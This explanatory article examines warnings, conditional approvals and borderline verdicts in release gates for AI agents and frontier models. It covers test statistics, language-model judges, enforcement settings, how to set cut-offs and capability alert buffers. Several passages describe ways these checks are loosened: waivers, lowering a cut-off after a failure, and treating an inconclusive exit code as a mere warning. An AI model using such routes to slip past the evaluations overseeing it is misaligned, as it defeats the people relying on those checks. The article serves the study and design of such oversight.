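# Warnings, conditional approvals and borderline results in AI release decisions

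## What a middle verdict is and where it appears

Developers test an AI model or agent before they release it. (An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks such as filing a form or sending a payment.) Someone then has to use the test scores and logs to make a decision. Many procedures for doing this allow a third outcome between "release" and "block", which may be called a warning, manual review or conditional approval. It is often unclear whether this third outcome changes what reaches users or only delays it.

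*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Luong Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a simple middle verdict for agents meant for banks, insurers or hospitals, based on how they perform on simulated tasks. An agent that passes at least 95% of them goes into production, and one that passes fewer than 80% stays out. An agent in between gets the verdict "Conditional", and a person with the right level of authority must approve it before deployment.

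A release gate is a procedure like this one, which turns test results into a decision on whether a model or agent may be released. A cut-off is the value at which one verdict changes to the next, so this gate has two, at 80% and 95%. A middle verdict is any outcome between plain release and plain block. A cut-off can also be called a threshold, but companies that build the most capable models also use that word for a level of dangerous ability at which their own policies call for stronger safeguards. A developer may still release a model that has crossed this kind of threshold, called a capability threshold.

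Middle verdicts also differ in whether they block a release. "Conditional" is a hard stop, which prevents the release unless someone else lifts it. A soft stop is a warning that the user can dismiss. In the sample code in Mastra's *Gates and verdicts*, a guide to a toolkit for building agents, the verdict "failed" ends the release process, while the middle verdict, "scored", only prints a warning.

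### Three findings under one label

Suppose three agents arrive at the 95%/80% gate and each scores 90%.

One agent passed 18 of 20 tasks. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true pass rates that fit the result) runs from about 70% to 97%, so the agent might deserve any of the three verdicts. Another passed 1,800 of 2,000. Its interval runs from about 89% to 91%, so more testing would add little to the finding that it fails about one task in ten. The last agent passed 180 of 200. The other 20 tasks never ran because the test software crashed, but the gate counted them as failures.

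All three agents are labelled "Conditional", so a reviewer who sees only the label cannot tell what to ask for. The agent with 20 results needs more tests, the agent with 2,000 needs a fix or a condition on how people use it, and the third needs its 20 missing tests.

**Noisy evidence.** *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses the verdict "inconclusive" when the evidence is too noisy to show whether an agent meets the required success rate. An agent passes only if its whole confidence interval lies at or above that rate, and fails only if the whole interval lies below it. If the required rate is 85% and an agent succeeds in 90% of its trials, the verdict is inconclusive at 50 or 100 trials and a pass at 200, where the lower end of the interval is just over 85%.

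Running more trials can resolve an inconclusive result, but it is expensive. Bhardwaj puts a complex run on a leading model at $5 to $15, so running 50 scenarios 100 times each costs $25,000 to $75,000. More trials also help least when an agent's true pass rate is close to the cut-off. If the rate is exactly at the 85% cut-off, the result will nearly always stay inconclusive, however many trials the team runs. Such a result is borderline in the strict sense, meaning it is too close to the cut-off, or too uncertain, to place the system clearly on one side.

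Some gates pass a new version unless there is evidence that it is worse. Spinnaker, an open-source tool for releasing software, supports "canary" tests, in which engineers send a small share of live traffic to a new version and compare it with a fresh copy of the old one. The default method flags a measurement only when a statistical test shows a difference with 98% confidence. In an example from Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works*, response time rises by 23% against an allowed 20%, but the new version passes because the data vary too much. Bhardwaj instead requires evidence that an agent is good enough, so the same noisy data can hold up a release under that rule.

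Some middle verdicts are for a real but moderate problem, where the evidence is good and the difficulty is deciding what to do about it. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) has a band called "Ready with caveats" for agents that reach a review level but still need monitoring, restrictions or repairs. *The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026) divides the middle more finely. "Go with reservations" permits the project with conditions, "rework" sends the proposal back for changes, and "suspension" holds it until some prerequisite is in place. In Canale's example, a readiness review finds the operating manual still in draft. The reviewer approves the project on condition that someone finishes the manual, so the review ends before the manual is finished.

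The finer labels have a practical advantage over a single "Conditional", because each one names the next step.

**Missing evidence.** In *AGO AI Quality Gate*, Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026) describe a gate for systems that answer questions from a company's own documents. They found that test records often had gaps because the documents behind an answer were absent or the model that graded the answers returned garbled output. They warn that averaging what remains confuses "measured as bad" with "not measured". Their gate has four outcomes (promote, manual review, block and not evaluable), and missing evidence can never lead to "promote". Bousetouane's stricter approach blocks release until the developer supplies any missing required evidence.

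Spinnaker is more lenient about missing data. By default it leaves a measurement with no data out of the score, and fails the new version only when half or more of all measurements are empty. A team can also choose to count missing values as zero. That makes sense for error counts, where no data may mean no errors, but two empty records then match and the measurement passes. So the same missing data can lead to a block, a review or a pass, depending on the gate and on a setting chosen long before the release.

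### Everyday gates and frontier decisions

*Introducing Kayenta* (Kaul and Phillips) describes the canary-testing service that Google and Netflix built for Spinnaker. If a release scored "marginal", a person could be asked to approve it. But Netflix expected the service to make thousands of judgments a day by the end of 2018, and an engineer at Waze, which had more than 1,000 release pipelines, said human intervention could be "a huge blocker".

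At that volume, teams tend to keep the middle narrow. In Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, a score between the two cut-offs only allows the test to continue, and the new version fails unless its final run reaches the higher cut-off. SonarQube, a widely used code checker, removed warnings in version 7.6 as part of a clean-up of "confusing options", according to a reply in the *Quality Gate condition* thread on its user forum. Other vendors keep them. JFrog's commercial gate, for example, gives a version that breaks a rule either "Fail" or "Warning".

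*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) measures how many risky code changes Meta can catch by holding some of them for review. Engineers there rank changes by the predicted risk of a severe incident and apply one of four levels of gating, from green (none) through weekend and yellow to red. Under their baseline model, holding the riskiest 10% of changes captured 27.9% of those that led to severe incidents, and holding the riskiest 50% captured 84.6%. Their better language models improved on this, capturing about one and a half times as many at the 10% level. Even so, a team that wants to review most of the dangerous changes has to review many harmless ones too.

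Decisions about frontier models, the most capable ones, are much rarer, and senior staff make them, though they have become more common. Developers publish a system card with a model to report on its tests and safeguards. In 2026 Anthropic published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, one for Claude Mythos Preview in April, two in June (one for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then one for Claude Sonnet 5), one for Claude Opus 5 in July and a sixth on 1 September. That is close to one a month.

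A middle verdict can also be a period of repeated assessment instead of a separate result. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for developers of the most advanced models works this way. Under the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer that signs up must carry out a full risk assessment at least before it puts a model on the market. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the process also applies before a significant update. The developer identifies the risks, analyses them and determines whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. There is no separate outcome for borderline results, so a developer that "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability must either treat the risk as acceptable or repeat the process.

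### What can happen after a middle verdict

The developer may change the system by retraining it, repairing the fault or adding a safeguard, or it may restrict the release to selected users, limited functions or internal use. Limits on functions can apply to specific tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September describes one model released in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra safeguards that prevent some tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards.

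The developer may also test further, in which case the new results settle the matter or fail to.

A system that receives a middle verdict may also be released unchanged. Sometimes this happens by waiver, a recorded permission to proceed despite an unmet requirement. An override is any decision by a person to proceed despite a warning, whether or not anyone records the reason. Sometimes the team changes the cut-off instead. For example, if an agent with a 90% pass rate misses a 95% cut-off and the team then lowers the cut-off to 88%, the warning disappears without anyone having overridden it. Rasa, which makes software for building chat assistants, advises teams to set their release criteria before they look at a candidate's results. It treats changing a cut-off after a failure as a new product decision that should be recorded.

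A developer can have good reasons to move a cut-off, such as when the original figure was a guess. But whether the developer waives the warning or moves the cut-off, users get the same system that drew the warning, so the middle verdict was a delayed "yes". Where the developer changed or restricted the system, the verdict affected what was released. Further testing can belong in either group, depending on how the team does it. A team that decides in advance to run 200 trials and abide by the result is using the verdict to learn something, whereas a team that repeats a noisy test until one run passes is only delaying approval.

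### Why most warnings can be false

A false alarm is a warning about something that was acceptable. Even a fairly accurate check can produce far more false alarms than correct warnings, because most of what it checks is acceptable.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 changes are faulty. A check flags 9 of them and 10% of the 990 sound changes.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 9 | 1 | 10 |
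| Sound | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 108 warnings, or about 8%, point to actual faults, so a reviewer who dismissed them all without looking would be right eleven times out of twelve. If 100 of the 1,000 changes were faulty, the same check would flag 90 faulty changes and 90 sound ones, and half the warnings would be correct. The reliability of a warning therefore depends on how common faults are as well as on the check.

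The choice of check still matters a great deal. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) studied code changes at Amazon's Prime Video, where about 5% of changes cause a recorded incident. They asked a general-purpose language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to pick out the risky changes. It found 79% of them, but only 13.5% of its warnings were right. A smaller statistical model trained on the company's own incidents found the same share, and 92.6% of its warnings were right. Per 1,000 changes, the language model would give roughly 290 warnings and the trained model about 43, and each would find about 40 risky changes. The trained model did less well on public code from the Apache projects, where 69% of its warnings were right, so a team can't assume it would match the Prime Video figure on its own code.

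Small test sets also cause false alarms. Zeloni and colleagues simulated their gate on new versions that were no better or worse than the old ones. With 20 test cases, the stricter of their two settings blocked 49% of these versions or sent them to review. With 200 cases, the figure fell to 24%. When the new version was five percentage points worse, the gate with 200 cases still promoted it 22% of the time.

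The catch rate measures what the reviewer does next, which none of these figures cover. It is the share of unsafe releases sent to review that the review stops or fixes. If the reviewer in the table above stops 6 of the 9 faulty changes among the 108 warnings, the catch rate is two thirds. Four of the original 10 faulty changes still get out, because the reviewer let 3 through and the check never flagged 1.

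A software team can calculate these rates from its own records within weeks, but a frontier developer with perhaps ten releases a year has too few cases to do the same and may never learn which of its warnings were false.

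## How an agent release gate produces a warning

An agent can handle the same request well on one run and badly on the next, so a release gate has to turn a batch of runs into a single verdict. Three designs published between March and October 2026 do this differently. AgentAssay, by Bhardwaj, compares an agent's success rate with a required rate. Luong Tuan and Sanyal's certification scheme sorts agents into fixed bands. The AGO gate, by Zeloni and colleagues, compares a new version of an agent with the one it would replace.

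It helps to follow one agent through all three. Suppose it succeeds in 92% of its runs, and the team requires 90%.

### AgentAssay: is the agent clearly good enough?

A test scenario in AgentAssay consists of an input, a description of what the agent should do with it, and an evaluator that marks each run as acceptable or not. The evaluator can be a fixed rule or another language model. The team runs the scenario many times and puts a 95% confidence interval around the share of acceptable runs. Bhardwaj uses the Wilson interval, which works better on small samples than some alternatives. If the observed rate is p over n runs, the two ends of the interval are

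(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The agent passes if the lower end is at or above the required rate, and fails if the upper end is below it.

| Successful runs | Observed rate | 95% interval | Verdict at a required 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 of 50 | 92% | 81.2% to 96.8% | Inconclusive |
| 460 of 500 | 92% | 89.3% to 94.1% | Inconclusive |
| 920 of 1,000 | 92% | 90.2% to 93.5% | Pass |

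At an observed 92%, the agent needs about 865 runs to pass.

With only 50 runs, almost every plausible result is inconclusive. The agent fails with 40 or fewer successes, passes only with all 50, and gets an inconclusive result for anything from 41 to 49. With fewer than 35 runs, even a perfect record is not enough to pass. If a team requires a 90% success rate but can do only 30 runs, its gate can fail an agent or refer it to a person, but can never pass it.

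AgentAssay also has a rule for regressions, where a new version is worse than the old one. The new version fails if the drop is statistically significant and at least as large as a margin the team has chosen. It passes if the drop is not significant and there were enough runs to detect one of that size. Every other result is inconclusive. Suppose the margin is 10 points, and success falls from 95% to 92% over 2,000 runs of each version. The drop is almost certainly real but too small to fail, so the verdict is "inconclusive" and more runs won't change it. Someone has to decide whether three points matter, but the label doesn't show that.

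Most agents are tested on many scenarios. One failed scenario fails the suite, and if none fails, one inconclusive scenario makes the suite inconclusive. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of a clear pass on each of 50 independent scenarios. The chance that it passes all 50 is only about 8%, so the result of a long suite will often be inconclusive.

An agent goes to manual review if its test suite is inconclusive, or if it passes every test but the tests left too much untried, for example because they never called some of its tools. Bhardwaj prefers review to an automatic block because teams may be willing to accept an inconclusive result if a person has looked at it.

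### Spending fewer runs

Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run costs $5 to $15, so the 1,000 runs in the table would cost $5,000 to $15,000 for a single scenario. Sequential testing can lower this cost because the team checks the evidence after every run and stops as soon as it is strong enough.

AgentAssay uses the sequential probability ratio test, developed by the statistician Abraham Wald, to compare two hypotheses, for example that the agent succeeds 90% of the time and that it succeeds only 80% of the time. The test's score starts at zero. Each success lowers it by 0.118 and each failure raises it by 0.693, so one failure cancels about six successes. These figures come from the logarithms of 0.8/0.9 and 0.2/0.1, which compare the probability of each result under the two hypotheses. The agent passes when the score reaches −2.25 and fails when it reaches 2.89. Those limits keep the chance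 of failing a 90% agent to about 5% and the chance of passing an 80% agent to about 10%.

An agent that never fails passes after 20 runs, and one that always fails is rejected after five. If the true success rate is 90% or 80%, the test takes about 54 runs on average, compared with about 100 for a fixed-size test with the same error rates. Bhardwaj's example gives averages of 52 and 34 runs for this test, but those figures do not follow from the paper's formulas. Agents with rates between 80% and 90% take longer, averaging about 80 runs at 85%.

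Passing the sequential test is also weaker evidence that an agent meets the requirement. An agent with a true rate of 85%, below the required 90%, would pass about half the time, but it would almost never pass under the interval rule. Many results that would be inconclusive under the interval rule therefore become a pass or fail that depends largely on luck. The sequential test can still end inconclusively if it reaches its limit on runs. Bhardwaj recommends a cap of 30 runs for routine pipelines, intended to catch drops of 15 points or more. With a ten-point gap, many tests would reach that cap undecided.

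In Bhardwaj's cost experiment, on four models and three kinds of task, the sequential test stopped after 22 runs instead of 100 and saved 78% of the cost. But every run succeeded, so the experiment measured the saving only for agents that never fail. It did not measure how often the gate would catch a worse version or return "inconclusive". Bhardwaj is preparing further experiments with deliberately damaged agents.

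### The certification scheme: which band is the agent in?

Luong Tuan and Sanyal use no confidence interval. The example agent's 92% pass rate falls between their cut-offs of 80% and 95%, so it gets "Conditional" whether it ran 50 tasks or 1,000. The verdict is easy to work out from the pass rate, but it is unreliable when the test is small. With 50 tasks, an agent with a true pass rate of 92% has about a 23% chance of passing at least 48, which is enough for outright approval. With 1,000 tasks, such an agent would almost never be approved outright.

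A single pass rate also treats all failures alike. Luong Tuan and Sanyal describe a Vietnamese bank's agent that screened new customers for money laundering. In a trial alongside the bank's normal process, it handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a faulty setting dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. If those 29 cases were the whole test, the agent would score 93% and get "Conditional", although Vietnamese law makes the bank liable for a missed match.

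The score also depends on what the tests cover. The scheme's software writes test scenarios from a formal description of an industry's rules. In Luong Tuan and Sanyal's experiments on this step, scenarios written by Claude Sonnet 4 covered 48% of a checklist of 125 legal requirements, compared with 33% for scenarios built around imagined users. The Claude scenarios detected only 40% of the faults the researchers had planted in agents, so an agent could pass 95% of such tests and still have serious faults.

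Luong Tuan and Sanyal call their cut-offs illustrative and have not checked them against real incidents. No agent in their pilot reached 95%, so "Conditional" was the best verdict any of them could have received. The only condition the rule attaches to a "Conditional" release is approval by an authorised person. The deployment gate is still a proposed design.

### AGO: is the new version worse than the old one?

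AGO is for systems that answer questions from a company's documents. It first checks individual test cases. Fixed rules check for things like the right sources, guardrails check for leaked personal data or passwords, and a language model judge scores whether the documents support the answer.

The team sets each measurement to "observe", "review" or "block". A failure under "observe" appears in the report but does not affect the decision. Some failures always block the release, whatever the setting, including leaked personal data and missing documents that the answer needed. If the judge returns an invalid score, the software marks the measurement as failed and refers the case to a person, because recording a zero would make the judge's error look like a very bad answer.

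One blocked case blocks the whole version. Otherwise, one case that needs review is enough to send the version to review.

A separate statistical step compares the new version with the old. It estimates the probability that the new version's success rate is more than three percentage points lower. To do this, the software works out a range of plausible success rates for each version from its passes and failures. It then draws many random pairs of rates from the two ranges and counts how often the new version is worse by more than the margin. By default, a probability of 0.5 leads to review and 0.8 to a block. (How to choose such figures from the costs of each mistake is a separate problem.)

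Suppose the example agent passed 460 of 500 cases and the team treats them as one group. If the old version also passed 460, the probability of a relevant regression is about 4%, and the new version goes ahead. If the old version passed 480, the probability is about 74%, and the new version goes to review. If it passed 485, the probability is about 91%, and AGO blocks the new version. This step does not use the required rate of 90%, so a poor version can get through if the previous version was equally poor.

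### How far to trust the judge

Zeloni and colleagues tested two judge models on the same 1,200 examples from RAGBench, a public collection of about 100,000 questions, documents and answers from 12 datasets. Language models calibrated against people had labeled whether the documents support each answer. Guessing would rank a supported answer above an unsupported one 50% of the time. GPT-4o did so 78% of the time, and the cheaper GPT-4.1 nano only 60%.

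The cheaper judge always returned correctly formatted scores with plausible explanations, so a team could not have spotted the problem by reading its output. GPT-4o's results also varied, from 62% on legal contracts to 88% on its best dataset. Both models are old and newer ones may do better, but a team would still need to measure that on its own documents.

AGO starts each judge in "review" mode. The judge can block a release only after the team has compared its judgments with human labels from the client's field, on at least 30 cases for a rough check and 100 or more for real decisions. Changing the judge model restarts this process. A middle verdict from AGO can therefore reflect doubts about the judge as well as the system under test.

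### How many versions go to review

Zeloni and colleagues also simulated the statistical step, with 1,000 repetitions for each test size. The old version passed 80% to 90% of cases, depending on their type, and the new version was five points worse, unchanged or five points better. They compared the statistical step with a naive gate, which promotes a new version unless its observed pass rate is more than three points below the old one's. The table shows the results for new versions that really were five points worse, with AGO on its stricter setting, where review starts at a probability of 0.4.

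| Test cases | Naive gate promotes | AGO promotes | AGO sends to review | AGO blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.8% | 33.0% | 47.3% | 19.7% |
| 50 | 38.1% | 34.5% | 40.8% | 24.7% |
| 100 | 38.4% | 29.9% | 42.5% | 27.6% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 22.2% | 41.6% | 36.2% |

AGO promoted fewer bad versions at every test size. On the default setting, however, it promoted between 29.8% and 43.9% of them, sometimes doing no better than the naive gate.

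The gate also sent many harmless versions to review. On the stricter setting with 20 cases, it sent 38% of unchanged versions and 24% of improved versions. With 200 cases, those shares fell to 21% and less than 1%.

In practice, many more versions could go to review, because the simulation leaves out the rule that one failed case is enough for review. The simulated old version fails about 14% of its cases. If that rule applied literally in a 20-case test, about 95% of unchanged versions would go to review or be blocked. In a 200-case test, practically all of them would.

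### What the reviewers would have to catch

AGO's advantage over the naive gate depends on how many bad versions reviewers catch. With 200 cases, AGO promotes 22% of the bad versions and sends another 42% to a person. If reviewers approved everything, 64% of bad versions would be released, compared with 29% under the naive gate. To match the naive gate, reviewers would have to catch about 83% of the bad versions sent to them. Across the test sizes that Zeloni and colleagues tried, the required catch rate ranges from 80% to 94%.

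The naive gate gets its result by rejecting every version below its line, including 18% of unchanged versions when the test has 200 cases. AGO promotes 76% of unchanged versions, blocks fewer than 3% and sends the other 21% to human reviewers, so good reviewers could approve more sound versions and block more bad ones. But they would have to find the bad versions among many harmless ones. If one in ten new versions is five points worse and the rest are unchanged, only about 18% of reviews will involve a worse version.

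None of the three papers measures what reviewers do after receiving a middle verdict, or how well they do it. Bhardwaj's experiments examine the cost and sensitivity of the tests, Zeloni and colleagues' examine the judge and the statistical rule, and Luong Tuan and Sanyal's examine the test scenarios.

In *Structure Before Intelligence* (2026), an AI model reviewed results in automated scientific work. The model could approve a result, reject it or return "uncertain", and anything except approval stopped the release for that round. It approved every candidate it reviewed, though they may all have deserved approval.

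### What the software does with the verdict

A verdict has no effect until the release software acts on it. The software can record the result, show a warning, wait for someone with authority to decide, or stop the release. The team often chooses which of these it does separately from the test.

Sentinel, a tool from the infrastructure company HashiCorp, checks planned changes to computer systems against written rules. HashiCorp's *Enforcement Levels* sets out three consequences for breaking a rule. "Advisory", the default, produces a warning or a log entry. "Soft mandatory" stops the change unless someone overrides the rule, which leaves a record that the override was deliberate. "Hard mandatory" allows no override, so a change that breaks the rule can proceed only if someone removes the rule.

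In an example from HashiCorp, a change would open a system to connections from any internet address. Under "soft mandatory", an owner of the organisation can override the failure and write a comment explaining why. Under "advisory", the "Confirm & Apply" button looks normal and nobody needs to step in. Researchers have studied whether people pay attention to such warnings in web security and programming.

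Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, offers a similar choice for its security rules. In its *Pod Security Admission*, "enforce" rejects software that breaks a rule, "warn" tells the user, and "audit" adds a note to a log. Each mode can use a different standard, so a team can create a middle band without a score by rejecting software that breaks a basic standard and warning about software that breaks only a stricter one. Kubernetes' *Enforcing Pod Security Standards* recommends "warn" and "audit" for gathering information without breaking software that already runs. Teams can also exempt particular users or parts of the system, which switches off all three modes, so a violation produces no warning or log note.

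| Action | Rule-checking tools | Agent gates |
|---|---|---|
| Record only | "Audit" in Kubernetes | "Observe" in AGO |
| Warn and continue | "Advisory" in HashiCorp's Sentinel, "warn" in Kubernetes | "Scored" in Mastra's sample code |
| Wait for a person | "Soft mandatory" in Sentinel | "Conditional" in the certification scheme, "manual review" in AGO and AgentAssay |
| Stop | "Hard mandatory" in Sentinel, "enforce" in Kubernetes | "Block" in AGO and AgentAssay, "Rejected" in the certification scheme |

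Settings also determine what happens when something is missing. Some Kubernetes rules need a separate file of values, such as the maximum number of copies of a program. Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* requires the team to choose whether a missing file counts as a pass or an error. AGO's rule on missing evidence does not allow a missing file to count as a pass.

A verdict can also be given without showing how bad the result was. Mastra separates "gates", which require a perfect average score, from other measurements, which have a minimum score. An agent that passes every gate but misses a minimum gets the verdict "scored". If the minimum for keeping to the source material is 0.7, agents scoring 0.69 and 0.2 get the same verdict, and neither is stopped.

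AgentAssay reports an inconclusive result to the release software as code 2. Such software normally treats any code other than zero as a failure and stops, but a team can configure it to treat code 2 as a warning. The manual review in Bhardwaj's design then becomes optional.

In a gradual release, some users may already have the new version when a hold begins. Argo Rollouts, a tool for releasing software in steps, pauses an update when a test is inconclusive. In one of its examples, the test starts after 20% of traffic has moved to the new version. A pause at that point would leave that traffic on a version that had not passed, for as long as the decision took.

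A release gate can also be looser in practice than its published rule. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) describes three layers of tests for a chat agent, each of which returns "promote", "hold" or "rollback", the same verdicts as in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026). A layer returns "hold" when some checks fail but the pass rate is at least 60%. Under the published rule, a "rollback" from any layer blocks the release, and a "hold" sends it to a person. In the pipeline the team runs, only one layer is an automatic gate. The other two produce reports for whoever makes the release decision, so a "rollback" from either of them blocks the release only if that person acts on it.

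## Where to set the two cut-offs

Luong Tuan and Sanyal call their cut-offs of 80% and 95% illustrative, and Zeloni and colleagues let each team change AGO's cut-offs. A team can work out suitable cut-offs from how serious each kind of mistake is and how good its reviewers are.

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when a pattern recognition system should decline to classify something. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* summarises the model, which assigns one loss to a wrong answer and another to declining, and has the system decline whenever answering has the higher expected loss. The computer scientist Yiyu Yao developed a version with three outcomes in a 2010 paper on "three-way decisions". Yao explains in *Papers on three-way decisions and decision-theoretic rough sets (DTRS)* that a case can be accepted, rejected or deferred,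 and that the losses assigned to those decisions determine the two thresholds between them.

The calculation below applies Chow's and Yao's reasoning, which was not about AI releases, to a release gate. It adds the catch rate and uses invented costs.

### What each verdict costs

Let p be the probability that a release is unsafe. Let L be the loss from releasing an unsafe version, B the loss from blocking a safe one, and r the loss from holding a review. The average loss is then pL for releasing and (1 − p)B for blocking. If reviewers always reach the right answer, the loss from reviewing is r whatever the value of p.

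To minimize expected loss, the gate should release when p is below r/L, block when p is above 1 − r/B, and send everything in between to review.

Suppose L is 100, B is 10 and r is 1. The cut-offs are then 0.01 and 0.90. For a version with a 5% chance of being unsafe, the expected loss is 5 if it is released, 9.5 if it is blocked and 1 if it is reviewed. When review adds so little loss and the reviewers are this good, almost every doubtful case should go to them.

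Reviewers miss some unsafe releases. If they catch a share q of the unsafe releases they see and never block a safe one, the expected cost of a review is r + p(1 − q)L. The gate should then release when p is below r/(qL) and block when p is above (B − r)/(B + (1 − q)L).

| Catch rate | Release below | Block above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.010 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 0.011 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 0.013 | 0.30 |
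| 50% | 0.020 | 0.15 |
| 25% | 0.040 | 0.11 |
| 11% | 0.091 | 0.091 |

The upper cut-off is much more sensitive to reviewer error than the lower one. If reviewers miss one unsafe release in ten, the upper cut-off falls by half, from 0.90 to 0.45. For a version with a 30% chance of being unsafe, the expected loss from review is 1 if reviewers are perfect, but 16 if they catch only half of unsafe releases, because the ones they miss add 15. The expected loss from blocking it is 7. So a team with mediocre reviewers should block many versions that a team with excellent ones would send to review.

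When the catch rate q falls below 11%, the team does better with no reviews and a single cut-off at B/(B + L), or about 0.09. In general, review is worthwhile only if q is greater than r(1/B + 1/L). If r were 5 instead of 1, reviewers would have to catch more than 55% of unsafe releases to justify any middle band.

A reviewer who approves everything has a catch rate of zero. The loss from review is then r higher than the loss from releasing straight away, whatever the value of p, so review is never the best option.

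Reviewers also block safe releases by mistake, which narrows the band further. If they catch half of the unsafe versions and block 10% of the safe ones, the band shrinks from 0.02–0.15 to about 0.04–0.14.

Conditions work differently because they can change the loss, L, although a condition that only adds a signature does not. Suppose that limiting a release to selected users cuts L from 100 to 20. With a catch rate of 50%, the lower cut-off rises from 0.02 to 0.10, so a version with a 5% chance of being unsafe could go to those users without a review. This calculation leaves out the value lost by keeping everyone else waiting.

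These results depend on accurate estimates of the losses and probabilities. Liu, Yao and Li describe estimating the losses as a main difficulty in applying Yao's model. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance between errors and refusals when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. The paper proposes separate thresholds for different classes of data, and reports better results with them on remote-sensing images that combine data from several sensors. A release team could likewise use one pair of cut-offs for leaked personal data and another for unhelpful answers, since the losses and the reliability of the tests differ.

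### Testing AGO's default cut-offs

By default, AGO sends a new version to review when the estimated probability of a relevant regression reaches 0.5 and blocks it at 0.8. Working backwards from these cut-offs shows how bad each outcome would have to be for them to be the right choice.

With perfect reviewers, a lower cut-off of 0.5 is right if releasing a worse version is only twice as bad as having to do a review. An upper cut-off of 0.8 is right if blocking an acceptable version is five times as bad as having to do a review. Together, these cut-offs imply that blocking an acceptable version is two and a half times as bad as releasing a worse one. With less reliable reviewers the ratio is higher, at 3.25 for a catch rate of 50%.

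Those costs could fit a low-stakes assistant, where a slightly worse version annoys a few people and the team badly needs to ship. They fit less well with the point made by Zeloni and colleagues that an unnecessary review takes a consultant's time, while a missed regression causes a production incident. Most production incidents probably cost more than two reviews. At the costs in the table above, a version with a probability of 0.49 would go out with an expected loss of 49, although blocking it would cost about 5.

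Replacing 0.5 with 0.02 would still be a mistake. AGO's estimate starts from a neutral assumption about each version and does not factor in how often new versions turn out worse. It also treats the two test runs as independent even when they use the same questions, which overstates the uncertainty. In the simulations, unchanged versions received an average probability of 0.42 with 20 test cases and 0.25 with 200. A gate that blocked everything above 0.15 would reject many harmless versions.

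A fairer test of AGO's verdicts is how often the versions given each verdict are actually worse. Suppose one in ten new versions is five points worse and the others are unchanged, and the team runs 200 cases on the stricter setting, where review starts at 0.4. Based on the published simulation rates, about 3% of the promoted versions, 18% of those sent to review and 60% of those blocked would be worse. On the default setting, at least 3.8% of the promoted versions would be worse.

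If worse versions were as harmful as the unsafe ones in the example, and reviewers caught half of them, the cut-offs should be 0.02 and 0.15. By that standard, the typical promoted version should have gone to review, and the typical reviewed version should have been blocked. AGO's defaults would be too lenient, though by far less than comparing 0.5 with 0.02 suggests.

Zeloni and colleagues applied both settings to the same simulated results, changing only the review cut-off. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 let fewer worse versions through, but it raised the share of unchanged versions held or blocked from 17–39% to 24–49%, depending on the number of test cases. Whether the stricter setting is better depends on L, B and q, which each team has to estimate for itself.

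### How early an alert should come

A frontier model developer also has to account for its models improving between tests. A model that was safely below a capability threshold at one test may be above it by the next. An alert threshold, such as those in Google DeepMind's framework, is a lower threshold meant to give warning before a model reaches the capability threshold. The distance between the two is the safety buffer.

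A simple rule is to make the buffer at least as large as the progress expected between tests plus the measurement error. If a score rises by 4 points a month, tests are three months apart and the error is 5 points, the buffer should be at least 4 × 3 + 5 = 17 points.

If the capability threshold is a score of 70, the alert belongs at 53. The worst case is a model that scores just under 53 and sets off no alert. Its true score could be almost 58 because of the error, and three months of progress would bring it almost to 70. The next test would then set off the alert just before the model crossed the threshold.

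That leaves no time to respond. If the developer needs two months to build safeguards, it should add another 8 points to the margin and set the alert at 45. Testing every month instead of every three months would reduce the margin by 8 points, which would offset the points added for preparation.

Progress may also come in jumps. A developer whose scores once rose by 20 points in three months should plan for a 20-point rise rather than the average of 12, so its basic buffer becomes 25 points.

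Larger buffers produce earlier alerts, and more of them concern models that are still well below the threshold. With a 17-point buffer, steady progress and no measurement error, the alert would come at a score between 53 and 65. On average, the model would be 11 points below the threshold and nearly three months from reaching it. A developer that treats every such alert as a false alarm will lose the benefit of the buffer, which is meant to give warning before a model becomes dangerous.

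In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue more generally for a "margin of safety". They say that uncertainty about harm justifies stricter thresholds, and that the margin should be larger when the harm is more serious and harder to reverse. They do not give a formula for the size of the margin. A developer could apply their advice to the error term, for instance by allowing for 10 points of error on a test of biological weapons skills and 5 on a test of something less dangerous.

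### Three bands in British safety regulation

British safety regulators have used a middle band for decades, and theirs comes with duties. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, defined three regions of risk in a 1992 document on nuclear power stations, according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the scheme to hazards in general in 2001. It calls a risk "unacceptable", "tolerable" or "broadly acceptable", and gives these guideline figures for a person's risk of death in a year:

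| | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

HSE proposes an upper limit of 1 in 5,000 a year on the risk of a single accident that could kill 50 people or more at a major industrial site. It based that limit on a cluster of installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk to be just tolerable after improvements.

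The middle band is very wide. For workers its upper edge is a thousand times its lower edge, and most real work falls inside it. In 1999/2000 the annual risk of death was about 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 389,000 in service jobs, so even the service sector was in the "tolerable" band.

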